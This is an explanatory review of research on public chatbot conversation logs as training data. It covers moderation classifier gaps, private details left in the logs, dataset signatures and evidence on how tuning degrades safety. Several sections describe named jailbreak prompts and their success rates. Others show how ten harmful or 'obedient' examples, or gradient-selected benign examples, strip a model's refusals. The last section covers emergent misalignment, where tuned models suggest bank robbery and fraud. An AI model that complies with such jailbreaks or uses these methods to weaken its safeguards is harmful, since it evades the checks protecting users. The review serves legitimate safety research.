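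Gupta and colleagues describe a user who would probably have failed this test. Over several days, this person requested more than 30 versions of a time-travel story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, adding a magic scarf in one version and changing her school in another. The user revised the requests by hand, but the three that Gupta and colleagues print look like a template because their first 120 characters are identical.

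Fiction of this kind is a large part of WildChat. Gupta and colleagues had a language model label 573,453 English conversations, and it classified 34% as requests for fiction and 10% as sexually explicit. On 300 conversations that the researchers had labelled themselves, the model found 94% of the fiction but only 69% of the explicit material, so the 10% figure is probably too low. About 2% of the users who requested fiction made more than 80% of those requests. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction fell to 7.1% of the dataset. That figure is a better guide to how many users wanted stories, but a model trained on the full log would still be trained on 34% fiction.

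*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a filter for fan fiction about the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, added because one user had written so much of it. The filter removed every conversation that mentioned the characters Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri. If it simply searched for the names, it would also have removed unrelated conversations, such as questions about Yuri Gagarin.

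The same researchers found that many users pasted an earlier chat, with speaker labels, into their first message to get around the service's restrictions. A program that counts turns would treat such a conversation as having just begun. The usual loss mask also covers the pasted assistant replies, because they are part of a user's message.

Even without templates and fan fiction, WildChat's users are unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with a random sample of people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among the least active users of each service, creative writing made up 21.6% of use on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot. Overall, WildChat use most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users.

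### Which models attracted disallowed requests

OpenAI's classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 LMSYS conversations, about 5% of the total. It marked 33,968 of these as sexual, 21,167 as harassment, 9,499 as violent, 3,591 as hateful and 863 as concerning self-harm, with some in several categories. The flags were spread very unevenly across the models:

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
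|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 (22.8%) | 6,721 (21.6%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 (3.2%) | 13,463 (2.7%) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 (4.9%) | 2,112 (3.4%) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 (2.8%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 (5.0%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 (2.3%) | 94 (1.2%) |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 (3.5%) | 18 (0.8%) |

The share of conversations in which users sent flagged messages was seven times larger for Vicuna-33B than for the smaller Vicuna-13B. The counts include repeated prompts, so a few persistent people may account for much of the difference. The last column, which matters most for instruction tuning, shows that more than a fifth of the Vicuna-33B conversations contain a flagged reply, compared with about one in 570 for Llama-2-13B-chat. Selecting conversations by model therefore affects how much flagged material enters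 the training data.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) tested whether some models provoke abuse, using 777,453 English conversations from the same log. The share with a user message flagged as harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. After removing repeated openings, the researchers found that the rate for users' first messages, sent before the model had replied, still differed 15-fold between models, compared with less than 7-fold for later messages. Most of the variation therefore probably came from which users each model attracted, or from what people chose to try on it, rather than from the models' replies. The researchers could not separate the effect of who the users were from that of what they chose to try, because the dataset doesn't record whether users knew which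 model was answering.

### Two classifiers that flag different messages

WildChat checked every message with OpenAI's classifier and with Detoxify, which OpenAssistant's organisers used to check their moderation. It set a low threshold of 0.1 for Detoxify.

| | Detoxify | OpenAI | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

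Of every 1,000 user messages, Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier both flag about 37, only Detoxify flags 44, and only OpenAI's classifier flags 23. A developer who filters with OpenAI's classifier alone leaves in 44 of the 104 messages that at least one tool flags, or 42%. Detoxify alone leaves in 23, or 22%. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the tools disagree mainly because of missed messages rather than false alarms.

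OpenAI's classifier flags more of the replies than Detoxify does. About 14 replies per 1,000 are flagged only by Detoxify, 27 only by OpenAI's classifier, and 25 by both. Using only Detoxify would miss 41% of the replies that at least one of them flags, and using only OpenAI's classifier would miss 21%. Someone who chose Detoxify because it catches more of what users write would therefore have the weaker filter for the replies, which are the text a model learns to produce.

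Using both tools still leaves gaps. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* describes a test on toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had missed, mixed with some harmless ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the updated classifier scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. A version of Vicuna-7B tuned on about 6,000 labelled messages and 3,000 ShareGPT conversations scored 0.65, or 0.70 with an example in the prompt. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero without an example because it refused almost every request to judge a message, which suggests that a model trained to avoid toxic text may be useless for detecting it.

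Some disagreement between detectors reflects different definitions of abuse. Zeng and colleagues compared OpenAI's flags for harassment and hate with a list of patterns for insults, threats, jailbreak prompts and other pressure directed at the assistant. Among 1.5 million user messages, the patterns matched 31,755 and OpenAI's classifier flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were in both groups. An LLM judge classified only 8.1% of 223 messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier alone as aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes. After correcting for errors like these, Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreat the assistant. The estimate is uncertain because people checked only a small part of the judge's work, and they found four missed cases in a sample of 29 messages that neither method had flagged.

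A flag on the user's message doesn't show whether the assistant answered an insult calmly or wrote a racist joke the user asked for, so a filter for training data should also examine the reply.

Zeng and colleagues also found that different kinds of abuse occur at different points in a conversation. Jailbreak prompts and other forms of pressure appeared in 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones. In conversations with at least 12 turns, the rate of insults and other open hostility rose from 0.53% in the second turn to 1.25% in the twelfth. Checking only the first message would therefore catch many prepared attacks but miss hostility from users who became frustrated later. Users were also more hostile right after the assistant apologised (3.16% of messages, compared with 1.66% otherwise), but a bad answer could cause both the apology and the hostility.

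### Copied jailbreak prompts

OpenAI's classifier labelled 88.51% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual. Many users got sexual content from the chatbot by pasting a jailbreak prompt they had found online. Zhao and colleagues examined seven well-known examples of these prompts and counted an attempt as successful if either OpenAI's classifier or a second one flagged the reply.

| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Successful |
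|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% |

Together, the seven prompts appear 9,845 times, and these success rates imply about 5,100 flagged replies. Training on these replies would give a model thousands of examples of an assistant complying with nearly the same text. Many of the other replies may be refusals, so deleting every conversation that contains a known jailbreak prompt could also remove useful examples of refusing one.

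LMSYS-Chat-1M also contains many exact copies, which are easy to delete. Among the English user messages that either of Zeng and colleagues' methods flagged, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one. Their patterns for jailbreak prompts matched 6,403 messages, which contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Some of the apparent demand for disallowed content therefore comes from repeated messages.

Two conversations from the same log that open with the same request can teach quite different responses, depending on when they took place. In April and May 2023, the chatbot's replies in WildChat were toxic more often than users' messages. The rate for replies fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June.

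### How the logs compare with other datasets

Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's classifier on five other datasets, including Dolly, a set of requests and answers written by people:

| Dataset | User messages flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Dolly | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% | 0.45% |
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
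| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |

The two logs have far higher rates than the other datasets. The figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a random sample of only 1,000 examples, so the true rate for user messages could easily be half a percentage point higher or lower. Zeng and colleagues counted the flags on all 1.5 million English user messages and got 3.65%. The gap between the two logs may therefore be slightly smaller than the sample suggests, though the 3.65% figure leaves out other languages.

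Rates per message and per conversation are easy to confuse, but the rate per conversation is usually higher because a long conversation has more chances to include a flagged message. In the English part of WildChat, either classifier flagged at least one message in 17% of conversations. In ShareChat, which consists of conversations shared by users, Yan and colleagues found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the tool.

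Filtering removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, nearly a third of the full collection, from the public version of WildChat-4.8M, leaving 3.20 million. The public version therefore contains much less abuse than the service received.

### Private details that remained

Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used Presidio to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues checked what was left by running a commercial Microsoft detector on the users' messages in 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address. It found some kind of personal detail in more than 70% of them.

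Much of what the detector flagged was harmless. Most of the results were names of people and organisations, and the detector could not tell fictional characters from real people. It also sometimes mistook program code for a web address. None of the items it labelled as international bank account numbers were bank accounts, but most were access keys for online services, which can be just as sensitive. One item was correctly labelled as a passport number. The 70% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people WildChat exposed, but the keys and the passport number show that the first round of removal missed serious cases.

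Personal details often appeared in tasks that do not seem private. The detector found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People pasted in work emails, messages from friends and programs that contained an author's name and address. Masking the user's messages in the training loss gives little protection in these tasks. If someone asks for a translation of a letter, the assistant's reply usually repeats the names in it, and the model learns to write them.

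Other disclosures contain no name or number to detect. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics, such as sexual preferences, drug use, health and job applications. Almost 15% of the messages mentioned a sensitive topic that the detector was not designed to find. When the researchers checked 20 positive examples of each topic by hand, GPT-4's labels were correct for an average of 87%. Gupta and colleagues report that WildChat's makers removed more personal information after learning of these findings.

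Heavier redaction leaves more placeholders, as in ShareChat. Suh and Chang found placeholders in 28.2% of the English conversations they examined from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but in 0.8% of those from WildChat's first release. A model trained on that WildChat release is more likely to learn a real person's name.

The logs also contain many answers that mention sources without providing them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined replies from WildChat-4.8M and ShareChat that made a claim or recommendation and received a relevant response from the user. A program found references to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the replies, but a written web address in only 1.33%. The program searched for set phrases, so the first figure is approximate. Training on such replies could teach a model to refer to evidence that nobody can check. In WildChat, users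 questioned or disputed about a quarter of these replies. The log doesn't show whether those users were right, or whether users who accepted an answer had verified it.

### Recognising a dataset from its users' messages

In October 2026, Suh and Chang tested whether seven datasets would still be distinguishable after thorough cleaning. They used the five in the table of duplicates, votes and conversations that Chatbot Arena collected in 2025, and HH-RLHF, a set of conversations between Anthropic's models and paid workers, some of whom had instructions to provoke harmful replies.

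After removing duplicates and templates, they deleted known markers such as redaction placeholders and replaced every assistant reply with the same short label, so that a chatbot's style could not reveal which dataset a conversation came from. They then took 50,000 conversations from each dataset and used 40,000 for training, 3,000 for choosing settings and 7,000 for the final test. A pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turned each conversation into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict the dataset from those numbers.

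The classifier identified the correct dataset for 53.3% of the test conversations, compared with 14.3% by chance. It correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 25.7% of those from WildChat-4.8M, which it often confused with the first WildChat release. A dataset signature is the set of features that make such predictions possible.

Suh and Chang varied the classifier's input to locate the signature. They used only WildChat's first release, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat, so chance accuracy was 33.3%.

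| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All user messages, without markers or replies | 72.5% |
| The same, with the assistant's replies | 94.2% |
| The same as the first row, with markers restored | 78.7% |
| The same as the first row, in lower case | 71.9% |
| Only the first user message | 68.8% |
| Only the number of turns and of users' words | 38.8% |

Most of the information is in the first message, before any chatbot has influenced the user. The low result in the last row rules out conversation length as the main explanation. The assistant's replies add a lot, which is unsurprising because the three collections involved different chatbots.

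Differences in subject seem to explain only a small part of why these datasets can be told apart. Suh and Chang had a language model label conversations by topic, by what the user wanted the assistant to do, and by how later messages related to earlier ones. For each pair of datasets, they selected equally large groups in which these categories were equally common and the average number of turns and average length of user messages were the same. Accuracy at telling the two datasets apart fell from 78.7% to 74.9% for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 86.2% to 83.2% for WildChat and ShareGPT, and from 83.4% to 77.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, against a chance level of 50%.

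Topics and structure, as measured by these labels, therefore explain little of the signature. But the categories are broad, and the selection matched each one separately, not their combinations. Two groups with the same amount of programming could still contain very different programming questions. Suh and Chang also can't tell which part of the collection process creates the signature, because the datasets differ in users, incentives, dates and filters all at once.

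### Signatures in simulated users

A signature matters in practice if models learn it. Suh and Chang trained models to play the user by computing the loss on the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies, the reverse of the usual practice. Developers use such simulated users to test chatbots in long conversations. Suh and Chang trained one on each dataset, starting from the same pretrained model, and gave each a short description of the user's goal.

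They then paired simulated users trained on different datasets, gave both the same goals from a third dataset, and had each talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations identified which dataset a simulated user had learned from in 59.3% to 75.1% of cases, depending on the pair. A classifier trained on simulated conversations reached 62.9% to 91.5%. Chance was 50% for both. The simulated users had evidently learned part of the signature, even though all the markers were gone.

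The choice of logs used to train a simulated user changed the results of chatbot tests. The simulated users brought 100 school mathematics problems to two assistants, Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, revealing each problem in short messages over several turns. Qwen solved 9.6% of the problems with the user trained on WildChat's first release and 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat. The gap between the assistants also depended on the simulated user. Qwen did about as well as Llama with the WildChat user (9.6% and 10.0%) but was clearly ahead with the ShareGPT user (24.8% and 14.4%).

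Suh and Chang also measured how well a simulated user predicts what people wrote in another dataset. Let $\ell_{A \to B}$ be the average loss per token when a model trained on dataset $A$ predicts the user messages in $B$. The gap between the two datasets is

$$\Delta_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\ell_{A \to B} - \ell_{B \to B}) + (\ell_{B \to A} - \ell_{A \to A})\right]$$

Each bracket is the extra loss from training on the wrong dataset. The results for models based on Qwen2.5-7B give a gap of about 0.08 for WildChat's first release and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.13 for WildChat and HH-RLHF. The classifier also tells the second pair apart much more easily. Across all 21 pairs, the classifier's accuracy correlated with the gap at 0.86, so before paying to train a simulated user, a developer can run a quick classification test to check whether it is likely to transfer poorly.

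The models in these experiments write the user's messages, whereas a chatbot is usually tuned to write the replies. Conversations were even easier to trace to their dataset when the replies were included.

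## Whether harmful or poor conversations make a model worse: evidence from 2023 to 2026

A conversation dataset can contain many poor answers and still produce a capable chatbot, but ten harmful examples can be enough to undo much of a model's safety training. Researchers have studied whether poor answers make a model less capable, whether harmful exchanges make it less safe, and whether duplicates distort what it learns. Most experiments used data that researchers had altered or written for the purpose, so the results apply only partly to real chat logs.

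### Answers from weaker models

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* describes a test that used a real log. Its researchers tuned Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on two selections of conversations. "HighQuality" has 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and "Upvote" has 39,000 conversations with open models, picked using visitors' votes. The researchers compared the two tuned models with Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT, and with Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B, using MT-Bench's two-turn questions and MMLU's exam questions.

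| Model | Tokens of tuning data | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before tuning | none | 3.95 | 42.4 |
| Upvote | 19 million | 5.86 | 45.0 |
| HighQuality | 33 million | 6.03 | 47.7 |
| Vicuna | 370 million | 6.17 | 49.8 |
| Meta's chat version | not reported | 6.27 | 45.8 |

The researchers attribute the lower Upvote scores to the quality of the open models' answers. That may be right, but the Upvote model was also trained on 42% less text. Its conversations averaged about 490 tokens, compared with about 730 in HighQuality, so the two models saw answers of different lengths. Visitors may also have asked the open models different things.

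The gap on MT-Bench is small. Tuning on HighQuality raised the score by 2.08 points and tuning on Upvote raised it by 1.91, or 92% as much. On MMLU, the Upvote model gained only about half as much as the HighQuality model. Training on the weaker teachers' responses apparently improved chat answers almost as much, but did less for whatever helps with exam questions.

Vicuna was trained on 11 times as much data as the HighQuality model but scored only 0.14 higher on MT-Bench. The researchers conclude that the requests in their log are about as good as ShareGPT's. However, they warn that the log may contain questions from both tests. If visitors pasted in MT-Bench questions and GPT-4 answered them, the HighQuality model's training data may include some of the answers.

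The experiment therefore shows that a developer can train a reasonable chatbot on a few tens of thousands of conversations picked from a messy log. It provides little evidence about the effect of poor answers, because visitors had liked the Upvote conversations, and the researchers trained no model on downvoted conversations or on a random sample of the log.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison of teachers in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They had two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, write long solutions to problems from the same mathematics collection. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on each teacher's solutions and tested it on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. After 6,400 training updates, the best average score was 21.6% with the small teacher and 26.1% with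 the large one. After 25,600 updates, it was 20.8% with the small teacher and 35.5% with the large one. More data from the weaker teacher had stopped helping, which a short training run would not have revealed.

### Deliberate errors in the training data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) isolated the effect of errors by corrupting a known share of the data for three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. In some runs, the researchers corrupted the answers by reversing the judgement or substituting the answer to another question or an unrelated translation. In others, they left the answers alone and added typing errors to about 10% of the words in the input, or grammar mistakes to about 15%.

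| Task and model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
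| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers in the training data often affected scores, but errors in the inputs had little effect. Some figures are erratic. With 30% wrong answers, for example, Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions, far below its score with 40%. But damaged answers had more effect than damaged inputs in both models and all three tasks, as one would expect when the loss covers only the answers.

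The harm from wrong answers also depended on the task. With 40% of answers wrong, Qwen2 lost 37 points on reviews and only 2 on translation. The wrong review labels were all the same, so they can compete with the right one, whereas unrelated French sentences have little in common with each other. By that reasoning, a repeated mistake, such as a stock refusal of one kind of request, should do more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes. This explanation has limits, because Qwen2 also lost 18 points on the question task, where the substituted answers were random too.

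In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested whether the kinds of mistakes people make when typing to a chatbot harm instruction tuning. They combined three public datasets into 122,806 examples and damaged the instructions in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. The damage included misspelling, shuffling, deleting, inserting or replacing about a quarter of the words, or dropping small words such as "the". They did not change the answers or any text that the instructions referred to.

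Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.8 on MMLU after tuning on the intact data and 66.0 after tuning on data in which every instruction was damaged. On grade-school mathematics it scored 58.4 both times, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks its score rose from 63.0 to 66.2 with the damaged instructions. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaged instructions might even make models more robust. Another explanation for the flat scores is that this kind of tuning barely affects performance on these tests. The model had also scored 65.8 on MMLU before any tuning, so the intact data had produced no gain that damaged instructions could reduce. The result is still reassuring about misspelt requests, but a test of how well the model follows instructions in a chat would have been more sensitive.

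A solution with a wrong final answer can be harmless to train on if most of the text before the answer is useful. Kopiczko and colleagues divided the larger teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained Olmo 3 on each group. With 400 solutions and 16 passes over them, the model trained only on wrong final answers scored 29.3% on the science questions, compared with 23.4% for the model trained only on right ones. On competition mathematics, it scored higher on one year's problems (40.0% against 37.3%) and slightly lower on the other's (33.3% against 34.2%). The researchers suspect that the failed solutions come from harder problems and so contain more instructive attempts. This is consistent with the damage from substituted answers, which had no connection to the question.

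There is a fair case that moderate noise does little harm to a model's ability if the noise is mostly in users' messages or in small parts of otherwise sensible replies. The case is weaker for entirely useless replies. Neither study of injected errors used multi-turn conversations, where a poor reply also becomes part of the context for later replies.

### Toxic replies mixed into PersonaChat

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) mixed toxic exchanges into PersonaChat, the crowd-written dialogues from 2018. The toxic exchanges came from existing collections, including Reddit threads and conversations in which crowd workers tried to provoke chatbots. The researchers trained three models on 40,000 examples, 30% of them toxic, and measured how often the models gave a toxic reply to a toxic message.

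| Training data | BlenderBot | BART | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toxic examples | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 30% toxic examples | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
| The same, after deleting examples that a Llama-2 classifier flagged | 6.5% | 12.6% | 28.2% |
| The same, with a polite stock reply in place of each flagged one | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

When the message was harmless, the rate stayed close to zero for all the models. They had learned to be toxic in situations where the training data was toxic, so a developer who tested the finished chatbot with ordinary questions would not have noticed the problem.

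A second experiment used subtler training replies, which agreed with a toxic user, stated a prejudice, or ignored signs that the user was in distress. When these made up 10% of the training data, the rate of bad replies rose from 10–13% to 60–80%. The classifier that counted the bad replies detected only about 60% of known examples, so the true rates may be higher.

The last two rows of the table show an advantage of keeping users' abusive messages in the training data. Deleting flagged exchanges means the model can learn how to respond to abuse only from the exchanges that the filter missed. However, the stock reply that Cheruvu and colleagues used begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", so a model that learns it may be polite but not very helpful.

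Both doses are higher than the 4% to 5% of replies that OpenAI's classifier flagged in the public logs. Cheruvu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1% was enough to make a chatbot toxic, so a lower dose isn't necessarily safe.

### Ten harmful examples

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is much easier to damage than its general ability. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further tuned two finished chatbots, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They sent each one 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst rating.

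| Further tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 5.5% | 0% to 0.6% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 87.3% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 23.9% | 12.1% |

The figures for untuned models vary because each experiment used a different system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model before the user's message. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. The ten examples of an obedient assistant contained nothing harmful, only an assistant that introduced itself under a new name and cheerfully agreed to innocent requests.

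The harmful examples came from a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, so similar exchanges could easily occur in a service log. They would make up a much smaller share of the log, however, whereas Qi and colleagues trained only on harmful examples, for five passes, with a system prompt that told the model always to carry out the user's instructions. When they mixed the 100 harmful examples with 100 refusals, the harmfulness rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a small percentage of harmful examples reduced safety even though the rest of the data was harmless.

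Moderation classifiers would have caught few of these examples. OpenAI's classifier flagged 21 of the 100 harmful answers, and Detoxify, with a threshold of 0.7, flagged 27. GPT-4, given a detailed description of the policy, gave all 100 the worst rating, so the cheaper tools missed harm that could be detected. Many harmful answers are probably calm, helpful instructions with no rude words.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

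The Alpaca and Dolly results are harder to explain, because both datasets consist of ordinary requests and answers. Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed. Harmful answers increased substantially in every case. Depending on the seed, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over Dolly. Researchers who train only one model per condition could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the data.

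They then kept the questions and replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did far less damage, and one pass over the Dolly version even made the model slightly safer. The main cause of the damage is therefore something about answers written by people or other models, rather than the tuning process itself. Training on such answers moves the model away from the behaviour it had learned, even when the answers are harmless.

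He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. Their method follows from how training works. A small training step on an example $z$ moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell(z)$. If $\eta$ is the size of the step, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z), \nabla\ell(z') \rangle$$

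where the angle brackets denote a dot product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $z$ also teaches the model some of $z'$. He and colleagues calculated the average gradient for ten harmful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$, and for safe responses to the same ten requests, $g_{\text{safe}}$. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because those usually reveal whether the model is refusing. Each harmless example with gradient $g(z)$ then received the score

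$$s(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

After training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, Llama-2-7B-Chat fully complied with 66.5% of 520 harmful requests, about the same as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). It complied with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.8% after training on the 100 with the lowest scores. With Dolly, it complied with 53.3% after training on the highest-scoring examples and 8.2% after training on random ones. The results for the highest-scoring Dolly examples varied widely between runs, but the difference from random ones is too large to be due to chance.

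Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics, and random mathematics problems did more damage than random examples from broader datasets. This may be because compliance with a dangerous request often starts with the first item of a list, while a refusal starts with an apology. Training on answers that open with "1." would then make the apology less likely. If so, much of ShareGPT could have the same effect, because ChatGPT uses lists very often. No filter for toxic or low-quality text would remove such answers, and most developers would want to keep them.

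All these experiments began with a chatbot that already had safety training. A developer who tunes a pretrained model has fewer refusals to lose and can add safety training afterwards. The danger is greatest for someone who adapts a finished chatbot to a new purpose with a conversation dataset. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) recommends testing models before and after such tuning, and notes that none of the community-tuned models it examined had published safety evaluations. Adding refusals to the dataset helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better.

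### Emergent misalignment

Bad answers on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws, and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

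Training GPT-4o on wrong answers about any of the subjects made its behavior broadly malicious, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder to find in a dataset.

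To explain this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions made such answers less common. The researchers suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that a bad character fits all 6,000 wrong answers. In their account, making that character more prominent lowers the training loss but also brings out the character's other behaviors.

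The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, while for health advice it appeared when only 25% was subtly wrong. The bad-character feature was already more active at 5% bad data, a level at which the model's answers had not changed. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that the insecure code had caused, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

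Later experiments have confirmed the effect and clarified its conditions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. The training method also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code brought out a bad character when done with LoRA, which makes a small adjustment to the parameters, but not when done with full fine-tuning on the same data.

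### From constructed data to chat logs

In these experiments, researchers asked models to write the wrong answers, and the datasets were uniformly bad, which real conversations seldom are. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on data from people: vulnerable code from public repositories, poor solutions to mathematics problems, and faulty questions and answers on many subjects. The model became incoherent, and some of its garbled answers counted as malicious. When the researchers limited incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset. The bad-character feature was not very active either, so they think this was probably a different effect.

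In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for text that activated bad-character features in open models. They found villains from fiction, stories of domination and cynical opinion pieces. They turned the best matches into answers, had a model write a suitable request for each, and tuned on the pairs. At most 4.6% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers on the same themes. After training on those, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Pairs based on random web pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model, so the themes mattered as well as the style.

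Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the model's phrasing caused the difference. They also know of no case of emergent misalignment from tuning on human-written data. That is encouraging for crowd-sourced dialogues, but much less so for service logs and ShareGPT. In those, a model wrote every reply and all the text is in the form of requests and answers, so they more closely resemble the data that produced emergent misalignment.

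In other respects, chat logs are less like the constructed data used to study emergent misalignment. Much of the flagged material in WildChat is sexual content that users asked for. In the constructed data, an unsuspecting person asks for help and gets dangerous advice, which fits a malicious character better. Logs do contain wrong medical and legal advice, but these are unintentional errors by weak models, surrounded by good answers. Wang and colleagues found that the bad-character feature activates strongly on jailbreak prompts and offensive replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so that log does contain some material that fits a malicious character. It is still unknown whether training on an unfiltered log would cause emergent misalignment, and I expect it to depend on how concentrated the bad advice is.

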